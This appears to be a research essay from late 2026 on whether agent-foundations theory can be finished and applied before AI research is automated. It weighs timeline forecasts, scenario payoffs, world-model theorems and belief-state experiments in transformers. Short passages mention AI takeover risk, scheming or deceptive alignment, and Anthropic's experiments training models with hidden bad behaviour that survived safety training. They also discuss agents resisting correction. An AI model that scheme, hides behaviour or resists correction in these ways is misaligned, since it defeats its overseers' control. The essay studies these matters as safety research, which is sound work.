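Soares was too pessimistic about idealised reasoning. Logical uncertainty did better than he predicted in 2015, and Vingean reflection scored a 4 in 2016 when he had expected a 1. He was too optimistic about error tolerance, which scored 1 in both years against a predicted 3, and slightly too optimistic about value specification in 2016. Error tolerance and value specification are arguably the topics a developer would most want help with, so a research programme can move as fast as planned overall and still lack the parts that safety needs.

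Soares was grading his own organisation, so he had reasons to see both good progress and good forecasting. He gave error tolerance two successive scores of 1, which suggests he wasn't simply being kind. The bigger problem is that the scale measures the largest result in a topic that year, not how much work remained, so a topic could score 5 every year for 50 years and still be unfinished. The low predictions for 2017 are also hard to interpret because they partly reflect how many hours MIRI meant to spend on each topic. MIRI was starting other, unpublished research at the time, and its staff had come to think AGI before 2035 somewhat more likely.

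"Logical Induction" came out in 2016, less than two years after MIRI's agenda listed logical uncertainty as an open problem. That is much less than 25 years, though logicians had been assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences since the 1960s. Work on error tolerance has had no comparable success in the ten years since.

### Forecasts in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder exists when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all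 white-collar work.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the date by which he thinks its arrival is as likely as not, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

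METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was their main reason. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, which so far mainly assists human researchers.

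Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that by November 2026 below 4%. They then made new forecasts in several ways. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Rerunning their old model and keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027.

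These forecasts deserve some caution. The forecasters published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and could not firmly explain why their model had been so wrong. Most of the change also comes from one report about one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

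Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and wrote that he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Ramez Naam disagreed much more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how people there use AI, and found that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that AI completes much shorter stretches of it. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's benchmark trend would predict. Naam used little if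 any data from Anthropic, because it had not released anything as detailed. METR's report and Naam's essay are mostly about different companies, so both could be right about the companies they cover.

The forecasts also change quickly. Eli Lifland's median for AGI or Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 that July and 2035 that November. In November 2026 he moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a different and easier milestone, from about 2030 to 2027. It makes more sense to judge a 25-year project across the whole range of dates, since researchers can't start again whenever a careful forecaster moves a median by three years.

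### Adding up the scenarios

The expected payoff of a theory is a sum over the possible dates:

$$\text{expected payoff} = \sum_s P(s)\,R(s)\,V(s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of scenario $s$, $R(s)$ is the chance that the theory is ready in time if $s$ comes about, and $V(s)$ is the value of success there. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how to plan for different dates, supplies a convenient set of scenarios. AI systems fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, of 2035 or of 2045.

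In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably develops advanced AI first, in a world much like today's. By 2035, current methods may have reached their limits and caused a slump, and other companies or a government project may have taken the lead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI probably improves more slowly after advanced AI arrives than in the earlier scenarios.

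Suppose, using invented figures, that the theory has a 1% chance of being ready by 2027, 15% by 2035 and 50% by 2045. This example leaves out the value of success for now, and assumes that safety needs the theory and that the theory fits the systems people build. The table compares two forecasters. One expects automation early and gives the three dates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The other expects it late and reverses those probabilities.

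| AI research automated by the end of | Chance the theory is ready | Contribution with weights 60/30/10 | Contribution with weights 10/30/60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| 2035 | 15% | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 2045 | 50% | 5.0 points | 30.0 points |
| Overall chance of readiness | | 10.1% | 34.6% |

About half of the early forecaster's total expected payoff comes from a scenario she considers only 10% likely. The late forecaster's total is more than three times as large, although both are assessing the same theory, researchers and difficulties.

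If the early forecaster reads METR's report and raises her probability for 2027 from 60% to 80%, halving those for the other two dates, her estimated chance of readiness falls from 10.1% to 5.6%. A deliberate slowdown would raise that chance by shifting probability from 2027 to later dates, even if it was undertaken for reasons unrelated to agent foundations.

Public argument about timelines is mostly about medians, but a median is a poor guide to the payoff. Suppose two forecasters both give 2027 a 60% chance, and so have the same median. One thinks that if automation doesn't come by then, it will almost certainly come by 2035, and gives 39% to 2035 and 1% to later. The other thinks a miss would show that present methods have stalled, and gives 10% to 2035 and 30% to later. The first gets a 7% chance of readiness and the second 17%. Lowering 2027 from 60% to 45%, roughly the difference between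 Lifland's group and Mowshowitz, raises the original 10.1% only to 13.5% if the later dates keep their proportions. For a theorist, when a forecaster expects automation if it doesn't come by 2027 can therefore matter more than the probability they give to 2027.

### What success is worth at each date

Some people argue for concentrating on short timelines because fewer people are preparing for them and they carry a higher risk of AI takeover. Forethought replies that this argument leaves out how good the future would be without a takeover. It defines a strategy's leverage as its expected impact if a given scenario comes about. For work against takeover, leverage is the reduction in the chance of takeover multiplied by the value of a future without one.

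The note's two authors, who appear in its appendix as Mia and Will, each estimated that value. Their figures are roughly the chance that a world which avoids takeover goes on to reach something close to the best future it could have. They multiplied four probabilities: that fewer than 20 people don't end up in control of nearly everything, that no other catastrophe such as a war or an engineered pandemic ruins things, that enough people with good enough values have power, and that those people then think clearly and bargain well. For 2035 Mia's estimates give

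$$0.80 \times 0.96 \times 0.65 \times 0.55 \approx 0.27.$$

She got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.14 for 2045. The 2027 value is lower than the 2035 value mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a small group to seize power, and the 2045 value is lower mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, are more likely to be in the lead by then. Will reached much lower values (0.044 for 2027, 0.068 for 2035 and 0.043 for 2045) but also put 2035 highest.

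With Mia's values in the formula and weights of 60/30/10, the contributions become

$$0.006\times0.21 = 0.0013,\quad 0.045\times0.27 = 0.0122,\quad 0.05\times0.14 = 0.0070.$$

The 2035 scenario now supplies about 60% of the payoff, the 2045 scenario 34% and the 2027 scenario 6%. Will's values give 2035 about 56%. (Mia's four printed probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. With 0.16 the share of 2035 would be 57%.)

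These figures are too rough to support strong conclusions, as Forethought acknowledges. It calls the publication a rough research note and several of its own inputs "illegible guesses". Its researchers initially thought the future would be better on longer timelines. After doing the estimate, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short timeline first.

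But for agent foundations, the 2027 scenario supplies a minority of the payoff under almost any choice of values, because a theory has only a 1% chance of being ready by then. For it to supply half, success in that scenario would have to be worth about 3.2, fifteen times Mia's figure, on a scale that stops at 1. The split of the rest between 2035 and 2045 is much less certain. The calculation assumes, for example, that a finished theory removes the same amount of takeover risk in every scenario, but Forethought expects less risk on longer timelines because more people will have worked on it and institutions will have had more warning. If a theory could remove only half as much risk in 2045 as in the other scenarios, 2035's share would rise to 72%.

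Forethought also gives a reason why takeover could be less likely on short timelines than it looks. Today's models learn from human writing and pick up a good deal about human values in the process, which may make them unusually easy to align. Short timelines make it more likely that the critical systems will be of this kind. Forethought still thinks longer timelines are safer overall.

### Whose work, and at what date?

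Which AI arrival date gives work the most leverage depends on who is doing the work and what it is for. Forethought thinks that people who already know the field and can start at once probably have the most leverage on short timelines, where skilled people are scarcer than money. They also have better access to the leading companies now than they are likely to have in 2045. Forethought advises funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, it tentatively favours 2045.

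Leaving aside how likely each date is, under Mia's values anyone who could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in 2027 than in 2035 should aim at 2027. Under Will's values, the threshold is 54%. An experienced theorist fits the description of someone who should aim at 2027, but in the worked example her theory is fifteen times less likely to be ready in 2027 than in 2035, so it falls far short of both thresholds. She might meet them by switching to different work, such as testing present models. If she stays with theory, she should plan for 2035 or later and judge her work by how useful it would be then.

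Knowing the total payoff also isn't enough to decide where the next unit of effort should go. With weights of 60/30/10 and Mia's values, an extra percentage point of readiness is worth nine times as much in 2027 as in 2045, because the early scenario is six times as likely and half again as valuable. But gaining that point for 2027 means doubling a 1% chance in about thirteen months, while one good student might add as much to the chance for 2045 over nineteen years. Nobody has good estimates of how much more work would raise either chance, and a funder with one more grant to give would need them.

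One of Forethought's arguments for longer timelines applies less to theory than to most safety work. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, the community would be two to six times as large after eight years and about six to 55 times as large after eighteen. This growth would greatly help work that can be divided among many people. In Soares's model, however, adding people beyond forty would not change the finishing date, so theory would benefit from the later arrival of advanced AI only because of the extra years.

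### What can wait

Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote about this problem at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute well before the current forecasts. Ord's "The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk" (2014) weighs reasons for doing work early against reasons for doing it late. The main reason to wait is that people see a danger more clearly when it is near, so early research may solve the wrong problem. The reasons to start early are that a field's direction is easier to change, skills and new recruits stay useful for longer, and work that must be done in sequence needs the time. Ord concluded that people should put more effort into direction, skills and growth over the next decade, and leave more of the research on specific risks for the decades after. That decade is now over, and under the AI Futures Project's forecast, advanced AI may arrive before another has passed.

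Cotton-Barratt's "Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time" (2015) argues for working early and for giving extra attention to dangers that might come soon. People will probably do more work on a later danger before it arrives, and extra work tends to achieve less when more is being done already. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra person-year is inversely proportional to the total, so it would do twenty times as much good in a scenario that gets 50 person-years of preparation as in one that gets 1,000, assuming the two are equally likely and equally important. Cotton-Barratt thought the chance of AI arriving soon, even if fairly unlikely, might deserve more attention than it was getting, because nobody could prepare for it afterwards.

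Applied to theory, this is an argument for leaving the work needed for AI arriving in 2045 to researchers in the 2030s. It works only if they can finish in time, and in Soares's model they can't. A 25-year piece of research started at the end of 2026 would miss all three of Forethought's dates. If the 25 years began with MIRI's agenda in late 2014, and all the work since then counts, the research would finish in 2039. That is four years too late for 2035 and six years early for 2045, though an interruption of more than six years would make it miss 2045 too.

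Work that depends on how things turn out can usually wait. It makes little sense to write detailed guidance now for a company or government project that may lead AI development in 2045, or to spend money that could be invested until better uses appear. Teaching is harder to put off, because a field that relies on new generations for progress has to recruit them long before it needs their results. Forethought gives outreach to school and university students as an example of work that is valuable mainly on longer timelines.

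A theorist could also put the theory aside for 2027 and return if AI research still isn't automated by the end of the year. The worked example gives a rough estimate of the loss. If readiness rises steadily between the dates in the example, it rises by 1.75 points a year until 2035 and by 3.5 points a year after that. If the whole field lost one year, the overall chance of readiness would fall from 10.1% to about 9.2%. Everyone in the field could spend that year on something more useful in the scenario that the early forecaster thinks most likely.

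Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case things take longer. Pausing theory work for a year could avoid both problems if the theorists came back. Suppose 2027 passes without the milestone and the remaining scenarios keep their proportions, giving 2035 a 75% chance and 2045 a 25% chance. The theory's chance of being ready would then be about 24% if work had continued and 22% if it had stopped for the year. But people who leave a small field find other jobs, and the students they would have taught choose other subjects. If the one-year break set the theory back three years, the chance would be 17%.

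## Does a theory of idealised agents apply to systems made by deep learning?

Agent-foundations researchers study idealised reasoners, while every leading AI company trains large neural networks by gradient descent. A theory could be ready in time and still not apply to any system that anyone builds. Defenders of the research answer this worry in three ways, which they don't always distinguish.

On the replacement view, nobody will be able to align what deep learning produces, so theory should help people find a better way to build AI. MIRI looked for one between 2017 and 2020. On the insurance view, theorists set deep learning aside and prepare in case another method overtakes it. On the universality view, any system capable enough to steer the world towards a goal has to reason in certain ways, whether engineers wrote it or gradient descent found it.

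If deep learning leads all the way to AGI, the attempt to replace it will have failed, unless companies or governments hold back until the alternative catches up. The theory would not be needed as insurance, though developing it could still have been a reasonable precaution. Only the universality view leaves the theory directly applicable, and it is also the view that researchers can most easily test on existing networks.

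### Ten years of foundations or twenty of hacks

Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose ideas about decision theory MIRI had built on, raised the problem in a 2015 public Q&A with Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. Dai found it easy to imagine that mainstream researchers would continue by trial and error, or by copying the brain, and eventually succeed, which would make MIRI's work irrelevant. He added that the work might even do harm if MIRI published ideas that helped other people build dangerous AI, and asked how Soares dealt with these concerns.

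Soares replied that he saw few ways to a good outcome. Either someone builds an aligned AGI from scratch that is powerful enough to stop misaligned systems from improving themselves out of control, or the world coordinates on a very large scale. He thought both were hard but building the AGI was slightly more promising. He expected the default path to end badly almost whatever MIRI did. He therefore thought theory that sped up AI would mostly make bad outcomes come sooner, but would also make a few good outcomes possible. For example, a good formal understanding of logical uncertainty would quite likely shorten timelines, but he preferred ten years and systems built on that understanding to twenty years and "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches bolted on at the end".

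This is the replacement view, and it only partly answers Dai. Soares compared a future in which builders use the theory with one in which they don't, while Dai was asking what happens if they never adopt it. "Logical Induction" came out the following year, and the companies built their present systems without it. Soares's answer leaves open whether the theory describes the systems the hacks produced.

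### What an agent's choices give away

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that for one kind of task a capable system can't get by on habits and rules of thumb alone, and must have some of the internal structure that a theory of agents describes. They give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where everyone has had a particular treatment. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the new patients. To keep making good decisions, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

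The theorem concerns an agent that is told how its environment has changed and makes near-optimal decisions after any of a large set of such changes. From those decisions alone, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of whatever affects the agent's success, or an exact one if the agent is optimal. The observer mixes two changes in varying proportions and notes the proportion at which the agent switches its decision. Richens and Everitt tried this in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables. Their proof makes no assumption about how the agent learned, and the universality view needs a result of that kind. But the proof covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as a diagnosis, and the set of changes is very demanding because it includes interventions on every variable.

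The sequel, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), considers an agent that acts on its world and receives goals made of several steps. For example, a robot at a sticky door might be given the goal of either pressing a green button and then having the door open on at most three of the next ten pushes, or pressing a red button and then having it open on more than three. A competent robot chooses the option more likely to succeed. If a tester repeats the question with higher and higher thresholds, the robot eventually switches from red to green, and the threshold at which it switches gives an estimate of how often the door opens. The tester can get this estimate even if the robot's builders put in nothing they would call a model.

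Write $P$ for the true probability that an action leads from one state to another and $\hat P$ for the tester's estimate. Let $n$ be the largest number of steps in a goal, and let $\delta$ be the failure rate, the most by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible, as a fraction of the best. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a door that opens half the time and a faultless agent with goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate of the door's probability of opening is within 10 percentage points. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the margin widens to 14 points, so even a rather unreliable agent reveals a lot about its environment if it can handle long goals. But for an outcome with a probability of 1%, the same faultless agent guarantees an estimate only to within 2 points, which doesn't rule out zero. Richens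 and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn unlikely transitions. This is a serious gap for safety, because many of the outcomes people worry about are rare.

They also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned anything about these probabilities. The main theorem assumes a finite world that the agent sees completely and whose rules never change. In their experiment, which had 20 states and five actions, the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates another of the theorem's assumptions. The average error still shrank at about the rate the theorem gives as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

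*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that one failure rate holds for every goal. It proves that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions from the current state by a fixed rule, then for any failure rate short of total failure, some sufficiently long goal makes the agent do worse than that. This weakens the older result's headline claim about general agents more than its proof, which needs competence only on a small family of either-or goals up to a fixed length. Lu and colleagues offer a local guarantee instead. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a single step, such as logging in to a website, it must have the probability of that step about right. For a faultless agent and the half-open door, their error bound at 51 steps is about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for the older bound. However, the algorithm in their main text takes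 the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a step only if the tester already knows that probability.

Two other extensions remove assumptions that seemed to prevent the result from applying to real systems. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to act at random and to see only part of its surroundings. An agent that acts at random must still learn a world model, although the estimate gets worse. This may be surprising, because randomised methods often solve a problem with less understanding of it. For example, the fast random test for prime numbers uses much shallower mathematics than the deterministic one.

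*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of bets. If one branch of a bet succeeds at least three times in four, and the agent's success rate is 5% below the best possible, it can choose the worse branch at most 7.5% of the time. An agent that sees only part of its world therefore needs a memory that separates the situations in which different bets are right. Nayebi took this style of argument from the theorist John Wentworth, so an idea from agent foundations has led to theorems about the kind of randomised policy that deep learning produces. He also states a limit of these theorems, which is that tasks force an agent to draw only the distinctions they test.

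Practitioners have started to use the 2025 theorem to make agents more capable. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as a reason to train language models to simulate the environments in which AI agents work. Whether this also makes agents safer is a separate question. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply the term "world model" to video generators and learned simulators, but Richens and colleagues use it to mean a table of probabilities that someone could work out from the agent's behavior. They say they haven't shown that the agent uses such a table to plan.

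### Looking inside the network

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it uses, and theory can guide their search. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started from the mathematics of ideal prediction. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from a hidden Markov model. This is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move.

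One of their illustrations emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle and sees "0, 1" can be certain that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "1, 0" is torn equally between expecting the fixed 0 and expecting the fixed 1. Both should give even odds on the next symbol. But the symbol after that is certainly a 0 in the first case and has only a one-in-four chance of being a 0 in the second. An ideal predictor therefore keeps a belief state, a probability for each hidden state, and updates it with every symbol by Bayes' rule:

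$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting symbol $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

The belief states of one three-state process form a fractal when plotted as points. Shai and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity, 64 numbers at a time, and found a two-dimensional plane within it that reproduced the fractal. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input. A second process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match, so many different belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal representations closely tracked distances between ideal beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.95,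 where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly tracked those between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The network had kept information about symbols beyond the next one, although its training rewarded only predicting the next one.

This is better evidence for universality than the theorems provide, because a theory of ideal reasoning predicted a shape that nobody built into the networks. But those networks were trained only on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary open language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V from 40 such processes, 30 of them newly designed. After 15,000 letters, simple linear readings of the models' activity recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the model. When the researchers overwrote the part of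 the activity that carried the belief, predictions stayed about as good if the replacement fitted the context and got much worse if it didn't, so the models were using that part to make predictions.

The models still predicted less well than their inner beliefs would have allowed. For the model that Balcells and colleagues show in most detail, typical accuracy matched that of a predictor using only the last three to five letters. The smallest model did worse, and on some processes was no better than a predictor using only the last letter. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes on which the models predict nearly optimally, which favours a theory of optimal prediction.

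*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) raises the further objection that a process which dictates an entire toy language, such as strings of three letters, shows little about how a model handles a real one. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the same kind of structure in Google's Gemma-2-9B as it read ordinary web text. He found 13 groups of internal features that might encode a mixture of beliefs. In five of them, the mixture predicted the next word better than any single feature did, which happened in none of three random control groups. He then pushed the model's activity towards different corners of each mixture to see if its writing changed as expected. On this test, the controls scored about as well as most of the real groups. Only one group, which seems to distinguish first-person from third-person text, did well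 on both tests, and its advantage in prediction vanished for intermediate mixtures, where a true belief state ought to show it most. Levinson fairly calls this preliminary evidence.

Trained networks sometimes represent something close to ideal beliefs, most clearly about small artificial processes. This supports the part of agent foundations about prediction. But the danger MIRI described comes from a system that has goals, and representing beliefs about a process's hidden state doesn't give a network goals.

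### Do trained systems have to pursue goals?

In the world-model theorems, the tester gives the agent its goals, so the theorems can't show whether a trained system will develop goals of its own. On that question, people in MIRI's tradition have often turned to coherence theorems, which start from conditions on an agent's preferences, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. An agent that meets all the conditions behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a score for how good each outcome is. People in this tradition inferred that sufficiently capable AI would stop wasting resources in this way and would therefore look like a maximiser.

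Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the conclusion is empty unless someone specifies what the utility function may depend on. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of the world in which it twitches as it does, and 0 to every other history. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about a policy that chooses actions at random, to which an observer might also fit a utility function and a set of beliefs. If every possible behaviour counts as maximising something, the theorems don't predict that a trained network will seek power or resist correction.

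Katja Grace replied in 2021 that coherence arguments still describe a force toward consistency. An agent that cares about outcomes but has inconsistent preferences keeps losing things it wants, so the agent, or whoever improves it, has a reason to fix the inconsistency. This seems right, but it assumes an agent that already cares about outcomes. It can therefore explain how weak goals become better defined, but not where they came from.

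Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, went further in 2023 and argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be open to exploitation. His main target was completeness, the requirement that an agent can rank any two options. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job and a holiday, even if the job pays slightly more. It might swap the better-paid job for the holiday, then the holiday for the worse-paid job, and so lose the extra pay for nothing. Thornley pointed out that the agent can avoid this loss, and keep its incomplete preferences, by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Wentworth and David Lorell answered that such an agent could often do better on average by committing in advance to certain trades, after which it would act as if its preferences were complete. Theory alone can't show whether real training pushes systems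 to behave this way.

Thornley wants to train agents with incomplete preferences. They would have no preference between being switched off sooner and later, so they wouldn't give anything up to influence the timing. He and his colleagues have tried a version of this on small agents in grid worlds. Developers using deep learning could apply the theory in this way to choose which preferences to train for, even if nothing forces trained systems to be coherent, and perhaps more easily in that case.

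Some evidence suggests that language models are becoming more coherent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected models' choices across many scenarios and report that a single consistent utility function fits those choices better as models become more capable. They doubt that adjusting outward behavior will be enough to control more independent systems. Shah's objection applies less here because the utility function scores described outcomes rather than whole histories of the world, so the fit could have failed. But the study measured stated preferences. A model trained on a great deal of human writing could rank outcomes consistently when asked, yet do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

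AI systems may come to pursue goals simply because companies train them to finish long tasks. Such a system could be persistent and resourceful without meeting the axioms of any coherence theorem. This is awkward for the universality view, because MIRI-style decision theory is about agents that meet such axioms or come close.

### Help without a finished theory

David Manheim argued in 2023 that foundational work helps people who align systems with current methods, even if no network ever matches the theory. He wrote that many safety projects in machine learning study problems that foundational researchers had identified years earlier. The best example is probably scheming, which Evan Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant (who co-wrote "Logical Induction") and others described in 2019 as deceptive alignment. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained language models to have hidden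 bad behavior and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it.

The example supports Manheim, but the experimenters borrowed only a concept that fits in a paragraph, and they didn't need a theorem about agents to test it. Someone who watched language models closely might have had the same worry a few years later. This kind of benefit also comes early in a research programme, when people first see what the problem is, so it is weaker evidence for the value of spending another twenty years on the mathematics.

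Manheim also argued that methods that control a roughly human-level system may fail on a much more capable one, so if policy and oversight provide another decade or two, somebody should use that time to work on the harder problem. He doubted that the people suited to this mathematics would do equally well at experiments on neural networks, so less would be lost by letting them continue. He accepted that agent foundations was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, and that it would be foolish to neglect work that was critical to the coming decade. He also counted it as an advantage that the research does little to speed up AI. A commenter replied that he kept running into ideas in agent foundations that looked useful for capabilities, and had held some of them back for over a year. Soares had conceded to Dai that the research carried this risk.

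### Will the method change?

The insurance view depends on a real chance that something will replace deep learning. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who uses neuroscience to study AI safety, makes perhaps the strongest case that something will. He thinks large language models get much of their ability from imitating what people have written, whereas humans developed language, science and industry without such text to copy, and their brains keep learning throughout their lives. He expects AGI to come from a different, more brain-like method that learns by acting and planning. Such a method might look unimpressive until shortly before it surpasses people, so steady progress in language models would not indicate that it was close. In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level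 intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan.

Benchmark results from 2026 make this harder to believe. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score was 0.5% at its release in March. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. Puzzles like these were supposed to expose systems that only repeat what they have read. Byrnes can answer that a puzzle which takes minutes is a poor test of learning that goes on for years, and Ramez Naam's evidence about messy real work gives him some support. But sceptics who have to keep asking for longer tests should lose some confidence, because the length of task AI can handle has been growing quickly.

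Deep learning has also absorbed most of the proposed replacements for it. Developers have added trial-and-error training, tools and long working notes to language models while still adjusting the networks by gradient descent. Even LeCun's alternative consists of neural networks trained that way, so the paradigm in this report's sense need not change even if he is right about language models. But his design has a separate model of the world, a planner and a module that scores outcomes, which makes it much more like the theory's agents than a chatbot is. The paradigm condition depends on how closely a system resembles those agents, and the training method is only a rough guide to that.

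Deep learning could also lead to a new method. If AI systems take over AI research, they may find a better way to build their successors within months.

### Late arrival and a new method tend to go together

If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, today's methods will almost certainly have done it, because no alternative has time to mature. If it hasn't been automated by 2045, the most natural explanation is that those methods reached their limits, and a different approach will probably automate it instead. So the theory is most likely to apply in the futures where theorists have the most time to develop it. Multiplying the average chance that the theory is ready in time by the average chance that it applies ignores this correlation.

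The early forecaster's figures from the previous section show how much this can matter. Suppose the theory's chance of applying rises from 20% to 40% to 70% over the three dates. Like the other inputs, these percentages are illustrative and not based on measurements.

| AI research automated by the end of | Probability | Theory is ready | Theory applies | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 1% | 20% | 0.1 points |
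| 2035 | 30% | 15% | 40% | 1.8 points |
| 2045 | 10% | 50% | 70% | 3.5 points |
| Overall | | | | 5.4% |

The average chance of applying, weighted by the forecaster's probabilities, is 31%. Multiplying the 10.1% chance of readiness by that average gives 3.1%, which undervalues the work by more than two-fifths. The correlation also raises the 2045 scenario's share of the work's expected value from half to nearly two-thirds.

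The chance that the theory applies could instead fall over time, from 35% to 30% to 10%, if each decade of deep learning brought more money, chips and trained engineers that made the method harder to replace. The average would again be 31%, but the payoff would be only 2.1%.

One way to read the 20%, 40% and 70% is as a 20% chance that universality is true, plus a growing chance that a suitable new method has arrived if it isn't (zero by 2027, 25% by 2035 and 62.5% by 2045). On that reading, a forecaster who was sure that deep learning would lead all the way should put the payoff at 2.0%. One who ruled out universality altogether would still get 4.25%, and one who doubled its probability to 40% would get 6.6%. Evidence such as the belief-state experiments therefore moves the total less than one might expect. Universality matters most when AI arrives early, and in those scenarios the theory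 is hardly ever finished. (Manheim's kind of benefit is not in these figures, since it doesn't wait for a finished theory.)

The payoff also depends on what causes a delay. Suppose governments hold back until 2035 the systems that would have automated AI research in 2027. Theorists gain eight years, but the systems still use the 2027 method, so the theory's chance of applying to them stays at 20%. The payoff rises from 5.4% to 7.1%. If the delay had come from deep learning stalling, so that the usual 40% applied, the payoff would have risen to 8.9%. A pause comes closer to the higher figure only if researchers use it to change how they build AI.

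## If AI systems can do the theory, do short timelines still count against it?

The worked example gave the theory a 1% chance of being ready by the end of 2027 because it assumed people would have to finish the theory themselves. Vladimir Nesov (2025) dropped that assumption in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that people can reasonably work on problems they have no hope of solving for decades, because AI systems may take over the work.

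Nesov starts from the period just before AI begins to improve very quickly, when AI systems can already do a good deal of alignment research, with human help or alone. People then have to choose what those systems work on, and they can only hand over research directions they understand well enough to describe. Developing a direction now makes it easier to choose later, and AI systems will get further with it if people already understand it well. If nobody had developed it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what alignment requires. So even a hopelessly incomplete agenda has some value as a prompt. Nesov mainly had agent foundations and decision theory in mind, since research on interpreting or controlling language models might well pay off without any handover. His argument doesn't depend on long timelines being likely.

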